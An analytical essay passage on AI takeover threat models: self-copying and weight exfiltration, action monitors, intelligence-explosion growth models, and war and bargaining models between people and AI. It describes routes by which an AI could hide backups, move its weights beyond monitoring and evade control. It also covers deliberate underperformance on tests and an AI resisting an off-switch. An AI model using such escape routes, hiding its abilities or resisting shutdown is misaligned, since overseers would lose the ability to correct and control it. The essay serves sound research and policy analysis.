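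But a stored file can't run without suitable hardware. With Dean's compression, a ten-trillion-parameter model takes up five terabytes. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory for the eight-chip servers that many companies use, and 14 to 20 for Nvidia's newer rack-sized systems. A model that doesn't fit on one server can run across several, at greater cost. Hiding a backup on ordinary disks is therefore much easier than finding somewhere to run it. The backup would also lack anything the copies had learned since training, unless they had saved their notes with it.

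### Shared learning and shared mistakes

When a person learns a skill, everyone else still has to learn it separately. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could each learn on the job and share the results, and so pick up missing skills very quickly. They could write notes for one another, or a developer could train the model on their experience and send the new weights to every copy.

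Agents already share notes on a small scale. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, ran their own experiments and posted findings to a shared forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap the task measured, in 800 hours of combined work. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. That comparison can't show how much the forum helped, because the agents and the people differed in many other ways.

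Sharing findings also becomes harder as the number of copies grows. If a million copies each wrote a 100-token report every day, each copy would have to read 100 million tokens a day to keep up. A copy that handles 10 tokens a second could read less than 1% of that. The copies would need summaries, specialists and some way to decide which findings mattered, much as a large company does, and each of these could introduce mistakes.

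Salvaggio's objection that copies add less variety than the same number of people applies here too. If a hundred people each had an independent 70% chance of judging a plan correctly, their majority would almost always be right. If a hundred copies had the same 70% chance but always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 70% of the time. Real copies would probably fall between these cases, because their instructions differ and models usually generate words partly at random.

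Copies with identical weights would also share the same weaknesses. If defenders found a message that made one copy give up its passwords, the same message might work on thousands. Developers who still had the weights could search for such messages by running their own copies, an advantage no army has had over a human enemy. The copies could warn one another once they noticed a trick, but a warning may not fix a flaw in the weights, and training a replacement takes a lot of computing power.

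### Whether copies would cooperate

Copies of a model are often said to have identical aims, and this matters more than their number. A million agents could be a serious opponent if they followed one plan, but not if they worked at cross purposes. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs coordinate against people. In a footnote, he explains how they might communicate, for instance by opening email accounts, but he doesn't argue that they would want to work together.

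Two copies of the same chess program have the same weights and the same aim, checkmate, but they are opponents when they play each other. Copies of an AI agent could also be opponents if one company told its copy to defend a network and another told its copy to break in. An aim such as "keep myself running" could also set copies against each other if there weren't enough chips for all of them, because "myself" refers to a different copy in each case. Copies would have a much stronger reason to cooperate if they all aimed for the same outcome in the world, regardless of which copy brought it about.

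Copies might also trust one another more easily than people do, because each could predict the others by considering what it would do in their place. People could try to use that similarity against them, since an offer that persuaded one copy to inform on the rest might persuade many others. OpenAI agents acted together when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but one episode doesn't show whether copies with different instructions would stay on the same side through a long conflict. Much of the case for an AI army depends on this open question.

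### Where people could stop them

Copies on a developer's own servers do have a single point where people can stop them. Mint reports that every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform goes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Such a monitor is only useful if it detects dangerous actions and the agents can't bypass it.

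In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies make most of the copies because running them is profitable, and the copies behave well until they have a chance to act together. Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of copies small would not remove the danger. It would leave unused chips, which Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", and a single AI that broke into enough servers could use them to copy itself.

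An AI system would have to move its weights to get beyond its developer's monitoring. Sending five terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about eleven hours, which gives the company time to notice if it is watching its outgoing traffic and can tell this transfer from normal business.

The copies would then have to choose between large sites, which offer more computing power, and small ones, which would be harder to find. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. But a government knows where a building like that is and can cut its power. Small groups of rented servers would support fewer copies and leave little computing power for training a successor. If copies were running at many such sites, shutting one down would stop only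 the copies there, and more could be started from any stored file that people missed, as soon as someone found chips to run it.

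## Models of self-improvement

More copies let an AI system do more work at once, but each copy is only as capable as the weights it runs on. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. In economists' later mathematical models of his idea, the explosion happens only if the returns to research are high enough.

### The growth equation

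Many of these models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

dA/dt = k × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of AI software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) counts software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is just as useful for research. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, R is the research effort that people or AIs put into improving software, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

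The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress depends on research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If it is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace only about 1.5 times, because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects the pace of further progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

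While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. With a fixed staff and φ below 1, the growth rate of A would fall. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Doubling A then doubles R as well, because the same chips do twice as much research. Growth speeds up if this extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which happens when λ is larger than 1 − φ. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio:

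r = λ / (1 − φ)

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

### Two worked cases

If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time software doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by about 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by about 0.71. Together they multiply it by about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If φ is 0.3 instead, r is about 0.86. This difficulty then multiplies the growth rate by about 0.62, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

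Here is how long the doublings take if the first one takes four months in both cases:

| | r = 1.2 | r ≈ 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | 30 months | 56 months |
| Next ten | 15 months | 111 months |
| Ten after that | 7.5 months | 223 months |

When r is 1.2, each set of ten doublings takes half as long as the previous set, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 60 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so some limit that the equation leaves out must take effect before then, such as a shortage of chips or data, or a maximum possible efficiency for software.

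With r below 1, there is no such date, but software still improves a thousandfold in under five years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. After one year, software would have doubled about 3.2 times in one and 2.8 times in the other, a difference much too small for measurements of AI progress to detect.

### Estimates of r

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Their report came from the research organisation Forethought, as did Davidson and Houlden's five months later. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They began with data on computer vision and adjusted it in steps:

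| Reason for the step | r after it |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Training more efficiently also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
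| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The steps are sensible, but several are guesses, and the final figure is close enough to 1 that changing any of the larger steps could move it to the other side of 1. The second step, for example, draws on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and leaving it out would halve the final figure to about 0.6.

Estimates from other data have a similar spread. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

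Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate where the acceleration would stop. They guess that software could improve by six to sixteen factors of ten after AI takes over AI research, and they make r fall steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. Part of the estimate comes from comparing a training run of 10²⁸ operations with the roughly 10²⁴ that a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They add further gains because a person sees little data, much of it unrelated to AI research. They admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

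Their other main input is how much research would speed up on the day AI replaced human researchers. They assume that 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, would replace each person. That would provide 900 times as much labour, but experiments would still need compute, so they expect software progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. One of the surveys they used for this estimate had five respondents.

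With these inputs, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. One objection is that developers would need time to train each new model, however fast research moved. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which some of the software gains go toward shortening training runs, and say their broad conclusion held. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

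### Whether research labour can replace compute

If an AI company suddenly had a million extra researchers, its supply of chips for testing their ideas would not grow in proportion. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and experimental compute about equal weight at the median, so doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only about 41%. This adjustment would cut r from 1.2 to 0.6 in the first worked case, but their own estimate of r, also 1.2, already includes it.

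That equal weighting is an assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, careful thinking can replace experiments, for instance by picking the few worth running, and the condition for an explosion is the same as before. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off if φ were that high.

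One study of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek found that between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In a model where compute itself is the input, this gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means one can easily replace the other.

But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best models of its time, and those models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

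So the same data support an explosion in one model and rule it out in the other. Whitfill and Wu also had only 27 observations, and most of them lacked figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They say both results could be wrong if this ratio changed over time, and that the second could be badly wrong.

Training compute could be another bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs. AI researchers with a fixed set of chips might therefore design better algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. But companies may have found that kind of algorithm because they expected to have more chips every year, and researchers with fixed hardware would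 look for other kinds.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They trace an improvement through the feedback loop by multiplying three numbers: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much gains in algorithms improve AI capabilities, and how much gains in capabilities add to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up by itself.

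They set the first number at 1, since both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. There is almost no direct evidence for the third number, so they calculate the minimum it would have to be, which is a 15% rise in research productivity for each extra point.

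Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would take roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold.

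This conclusion could also be wrong in the other direction. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be about 19% a point. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement a year, but list estimates from 1.5 to ten times. At ten times, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would be above it. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

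An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls by only about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues also think that an acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still matter in a conflict, because it might extend to cyberattacks, where a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

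Another objection, from Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, is that the basic equation treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. He points out that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

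Tadepalli's central estimates of r are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He says this 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its r was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. His model leaves out experimental and training compute, so it doesn't settle Whitfill and Wu's question.

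### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or go "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

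Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to think a small team of AIs, or a single AI, could do without them.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

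The growth equation makes Yudkowsky's point clearer. A mouse saves a programmer some time, so in Engelbart's case R hardly rose when A did. An AI that does the research itself raises R directly. This answers the Engelbart example well, but it shows only that the loop is stronger than Engelbart's, and r could still be below 1. Hanson's point about small insights also partly holds, because although millions of copies could supply plenty of builders, a system working in secret would have no outside users to find its mistakes.

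Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one project could leave all the others behind. Hanson thought that leaks and shared standards keep competitors close together, and that this was why the winners in farming and industry gained a smaller lead than the winners of some earlier changes in the history of life. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. If Hanson is right, a hostile AI would probably face people whose own AI was nearly as good.

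### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence but disputes the assumption that its intelligence would then grow faster and keep growing fast. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis talk of machines that would surpass the cleverest human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

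Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that a few years of rapid growth don't provide it. World population had been growing faster and faster when a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18.

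Eth and Davidson give the usual reply for AI, that a feedback loop can more than offset diminishing returns. Thorstad's chip example supports them more than him. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to sustain this rose about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes r about 5. There was no explosive growth because chips don't design themselves. If each doubling in capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. The r for drugs would be much lower, and AI could resemble either.

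The reply doesn't address Thorstad's point that growth has to stay fast. Davidson and Houlden more or less accept that point, since they assume a ceiling and expect a burst of growth that fades. The published estimates of r also aren't the strong evidence he asks for, because many have ranges that span 1. But people could lose a conflict with AIs whose advantage over them is far smaller than that of humans over mice, as they do in Karnofsky's scenario.

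### How much time people would have

The speed of the loop affects how long people have between a clear warning and the point at which they can no longer win. Suppose that point comes once software has improved a thousandfold after the warning. Nobody knows the real figure, but any fixed one shows how the time shrinks. In the first worked case, people have 30 months if the warning comes at the start, but only 15 months if it comes after software has already improved a thousandfold.

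The starting pace can matter more than whether r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that software now doubles every three months and that full automation would make doubling about eight times faster, so the first doubling would take around 11 days. From that starting pace, a thousandfold improvement would take a little under three months if r is 1.2 and a little over five if it is 0.86. In either case, a government could order a data centre to shut down within that period, but it would struggle to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

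A fast loop also widens gaps between competitors. If software doubles every four months, a company that is six months ahead has software about 2.8 times as good as its rival's. If it doubles every 11 days, the same lead amounts to 16 doublings, which makes the software about 65,000 times as good. Military strength wouldn't grow by the same factor, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that even small technical leads could turn into large differences in power, and that sudden gains would leave less time to build safeguards.

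All these timings assume that nobody stops the research. Davidson and Houlden leave out pauses to check that the new systems are safe or to let people understand them. A company running the loop on its own chips could stop it if it were willing to give up its lead. An AI system that had escaped to scattered rented servers would improve more slowly because it would have less compute. Its former developers could keep improving their systems on the large sites, but they would need a way to know that the AIs doing that research were on their side.

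## Models of war and bargaining between people and AI

An opponent that wants different things and is growing stronger is dangerous, but war with it isn't inevitable. Countries with opposed interests usually settle their disputes without fighting, though sometimes they go to war. Political scientists explain both outcomes with a model that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Some philosophers now apply the same model to people and AI.

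### Why rational opponents should make a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries ever fight when war leaves them with less to divide. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

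More generally, suppose one side would win with probability p, and measure each side's costs of fighting as a share of the prize. That side should accept any share above p minus its own costs. Its opponent should be willing to give it any share below p plus the opponent's costs. The gap between these limits equals the combined costs, so both sides prefer some deal to war as long as war costs something. This holds even if one side is much stronger, although the stronger side then gets most of the prize.

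The result also requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize or pay each other to make up for an uneven split. Under those assumptions, Fearon finds two main reasons rational opponents might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, because each knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to mislead. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it.

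In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published in AI & Society, Goldstein applies this model to AIs that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have aims that conflict with human ones. He doesn't assume that they have a government, since a loosely organised group of AIs could fight something like a guerrilla war. He argues that information failures, power shifts and missing focal points would be especially strong causes of war. Focal points here are obvious limits that both sides expect each other to respect.

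All of this assumes that the AIs would weigh offers against threats. People could not bargain with an AI that pursued its aim without considering offers.

### Disagreement about who would win

If both sides in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy them both. A split is still possible if each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, because each then wants at least $45. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, each wants at least $55, which adds up to more than the $100 available.

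Goldstein thinks the odds in a conflict with AI would be unusually hard to judge. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of victory, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Much of the fighting might happen on computer networks, and biological weapons would be useless against software. He accepts that both sides could find the odds hard to estimate without disagreeing about them, but he expects disagreement too, because AIs may analyse evidence differently, people may be overconfident about systems they think of as tools, and both sides may bluff.

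The point about analysing evidence differently doesn't fit well with the rest of the model. Fearon assumes that fully rational opponents with the same evidence would reach the same estimate, so he thinks different estimates must come from evidence that one side keeps to itself. His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining its plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a way into a country's power grid would have the same problem, because proving that it had access would show the defenders what to fix.

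Self-copying makes an AI's strength harder to judge, because that strength would depend partly on how many copies were running and where. An AI with copies on rented servers would have reason to hide them, since people could shut down any they found. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers" was very uncertain even though it covered an ordinary company with no secret copies.

Self-improvement makes evaluations go out of date. At the start of Davidson and Houlden's central case, software doubles every 11 days. At that rate, a three-month-old evaluation would describe a system about eight doublings behind the current one.

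An AI might also do badly on tests deliberately. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that people would halt if they knew it was highly capable. If hiding its ability is easy and tests often miss the deception, every highly capable AI in the model hides its ability, including those whose aims match people's, because they also want to avoid being halted. Catching an AI hiding its ability then wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

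### A worked power shift

Two sides can agree about their odds of winning and still fight if those odds are about to change. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a formula for when this happens.

Suppose people and an AI divide a total of 1 every year. If they fight, the winner takes the whole total every year from then on, but each side also loses 0.1 a year because of the war. Each year counts 0.9 as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. People would win a war started now with probability 0.7, but a war started next year or later with probability only 0.2.

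1. If people fight now, they can expect (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6.0.
2. From next year the AI would win with probability 0.8, so it could expect (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7.0 from fighting then. Whatever it promises today, it won't settle for less than that once next year comes.
3. That leaves at most 10 − 7.0 = 3.0 for people from next year, which is worth 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 today.
4. The AI can also give people everything this year, which is worth 1.0. Its best credible offer is therefore 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.7.

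People do better by fighting, even though some deals would leave both sides better off. Suppose people received 65% of the total every year, which would give them 6.5 and the AI 3.5. The AI would accept this now, because it can expect only 2.0 from a war. But next year it could get 7.0 by fighting, so it would have reason to break the deal, and people know this before they sign.

In this model, people have a motive to strike first, even against an AI that has done nothing hostile and sincerely wants peace. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of such a preventive strike. He adds that the side growing stronger may see the attack coming and strike first.

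The result depends on the numbers. Changing one of them at a time gives:

| | Fighting now is worth | Best credible deal is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| People's chance falls only to 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Their chance falls evenly to 0.2 over six years | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| War costs each side 0.3 a year instead of 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

In each of the last three rows, people would rather make a deal. When the fall takes six years, the AI can let people have everything for those six years and 30% of the total afterwards. If it takes five years or less, even that offer would be too small. The speed of self-improvement therefore matters as well as how far it goes, which is why Goldstein proposes capping the speed. Self-copying could cause a sudden shift without making the AI any cleverer, because a system becomes much harder to defeat once it has copies on hardware that people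 can't find.

Some deals would shift power between the two sides. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either. However, Powell describes a result by Fearon showing that two sides can trade such concessions peacefully if each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. People and an AI might therefore be able to negotiate a limit on its computing power in small steps. An off-switch would be harder to negotiate this way, because it either works or doesn't.

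Secrecy adds to the danger. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large power shifts come from a decision to arm. If rivals can see a state arming, the threat of preventive war deters it from doing so, and there is peace. If they can't, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. An AI that could copy or improve itself unobserved would leave people with the same uncertainty, and a harmless AI might be unable to prove that it wasn't doing so.

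"Striking first" might only mean switching off an AI while it runs solely on its developer's servers, or refusing to train its successor. Either would cost little compared with an invasion. But in the model, people are one side with one decision to make. In practice, the company that owns the servers would lose its revenue and its lead over competitors, while everyone would share the benefits of stopping.

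### Limits that both sides would respect

Goldstein's remaining cause, missing focal points, concerns how far a war would go once it had started. He uses a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should choose limited war only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

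Countries form such expectations around conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a border, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These work best when both sides have the same thing to lose. A country may spare its enemy's cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities. Backups make the problem worse, because threatening to destroy a copy of the AI is a weak threat if its weights are stored elsewhere.

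Fearon doubts that a failure to coordinate is enough to explain why wars begin, because two sides that both want to hold back can talk to each other. Talking should also help people and AIs agree on limits, if they have time for it. Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry between people and AIs, for example by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

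### Where the model stops applying

Goldstein restricts his argument to AIs roughly as powerful as people. He says strategic models don't apply to systems dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. A person doesn't bargain with ants, because fighting them takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk.

A conflict with AI could be unwinnable, in that nothing people did would restore their control, and still leave them something to bargain with. Suppose people had no chance of winning but could deprive the AI of 10% of what it wants by fighting. By Fearon's formula, the AI should be willing to give them up to 10% to avoid a war. If they could do only 0.1% damage, the most they could expect would fall to 0.1%. The claim that superintelligence leaves no room for compromise therefore holds only if people are nearly harmless to it as well as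 unable to beat it.

Goldstein's argument is about the period before superintelligence, when people might still win and could have good reason to fight while they can. It therefore can't show that people would lose to a superintelligence.

### The case for trade and AI rights

One way to keep the peace is to give both sides more to lose from a war. Goldstein proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they can trade with people and would lose that trade in a war. In the worked example, raising war losses from 0.1 to 0.3 was enough to make a deal possible. He also suggests giving AIs a place in democratic institutions, because democracies almost never go to war with one another, though all the evidence for that comes from countries run by people.

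The legal scholar Peter Salib has developed the argument for AI rights with Goldstein. According to Mohseni, they argue that if AIs had rights to hold property and make contracts, people and AIs could trade repeatedly and both would gain. An AI that broke one contract would then risk losing all the later ones. But they exclude the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

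Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about such AIs. In a 2024 post, which Mohseni also discusses, he favours giving AIs more freedom and argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who mainly want to consume things would be cheap to satisfy in a very rich economy, so an AI with limited wants would gain little by attacking them.

The economics writer Noah Smith makes a related argument that people could still have jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. The supply of AI would be limited, so it could be profitable to use it where its advantage is largest and leave other work to people. He allows for an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since it might then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

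### When AI no longer needs people

Mohseni argues that trade can't protect people for long. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. He calls their relationship mutualism, a term from biology, only if both are better off than they would be without each other, which for people means better off than before AI existed. A peaceful deal can fail that test, because people who would lose a lot if talks broke down will accept less than they used to have.

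An AI that doesn't care about people will give up more resources for their help the more it needs them. If it could produce only 40% as much without them, it would give up to 60% of the resources to keep their help. If it could produce 80% as much, it would give up at most 20%. In Mohseni's main example, people need a third of the resources to live as well as before, so trade alone can't maintain their standard of living once the AI could produce more than two-thirds as much without them. This is also his answer to Smith, since people may always have something to sell but still not earn enough from it.

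The AI's general capability doesn't affect this limit. A brilliant AI that relied on people for its chips and electricity would still have to pay for them. But the limit is the most that people could get, and they could get less. When Mohseni also lets the AI's bargaining power grow in the same example, people fall below their old standard of living while the AI could still produce only about a third as much without them as with them.

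People can demand more if they can do damage. If the AI could produce 80% as much without people, but people could destroy a fifth of its potential output, it would give up as much as 40% of the resources. A fully independent AI would leave people the third of the resources they need only if they could threaten to destroy more than a third of its output. Mohseni doesn't count that as mutualism, since the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

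He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people, people can do less damage to it relative to its output, and its bargaining position improves. He also assumes that people lose more if talks fail. The model doesn't prove any of this. In particular, AI's independence could lag far behind its capability, because mines, power stations and chip factories need human workers until robots can replace them.

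Once people have neither kind of leverage, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures care as the weight the AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. With the settings of his main example, and if the AI has all the bargaining power, the weight needed to maintain that standard is about 90% when the AI's capability is 10 in his units and about 99% when it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required weight keeps rising towards 100% as capability grows.

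It rises because he assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so the more capable it is, the more it gains from each extra unit of resources. He tested 16,384 combinations of settings with and without this assumption. A weight of at least 90% was required in 42% of combinations with the assumption and in none without it. These percentages aren't probabilities, since he chose the ranges, but they show how much of his disagreement with Barnett depends on what the AI wants. Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument for people who care only about consumption and an AI with a limited goal. He replies that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and that it would need to care about them to some extent before it let them.

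He also grants that an AI could leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking what they have. They would then be no worse off than before AI. But an AI could make them worse off without attacking anyone, for instance by outbidding them for land and energy.

Copying makes AIs' care for people harder to preserve. Suppose caring AIs leave 30% of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to multiply. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what each one has, those AIs lose 25% on average. That is less than the 30% the caring ones give away, so the misaligned ones spread. If the monitors catch 90%, the average loss is 45% and the misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a smaller share as misaligned AIs become more common. In this example, the misaligned ones take over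 once they make up more than a third of the population.

Laws might protect people even if the AI doesn't care about them. Robin Hanson has argued that a legal system that everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them.

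People would also have to use their leverage together. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled all the chips could do well for much longer, but everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

Mohseni's model also includes a power shift, because people can halt development before the AI becomes independent. They do so whenever they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. In one example, these wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the cases he tried when the AI didn't care about people, and in 86% when it put a weight of 80% on their welfare. Some care improved the present deal, so people had more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappeared completely only once the weight passed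 about 99.5%.

A binding promise about later terms would also prevent them, but it would have to hold against an AI that might by then be able to outthink whoever enforced it. Mohseni recommends negotiating such promises while people can still stop the AI from becoming independent, because afterwards they would be bargaining from a weaker position.

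## Controlled tests of self-copying

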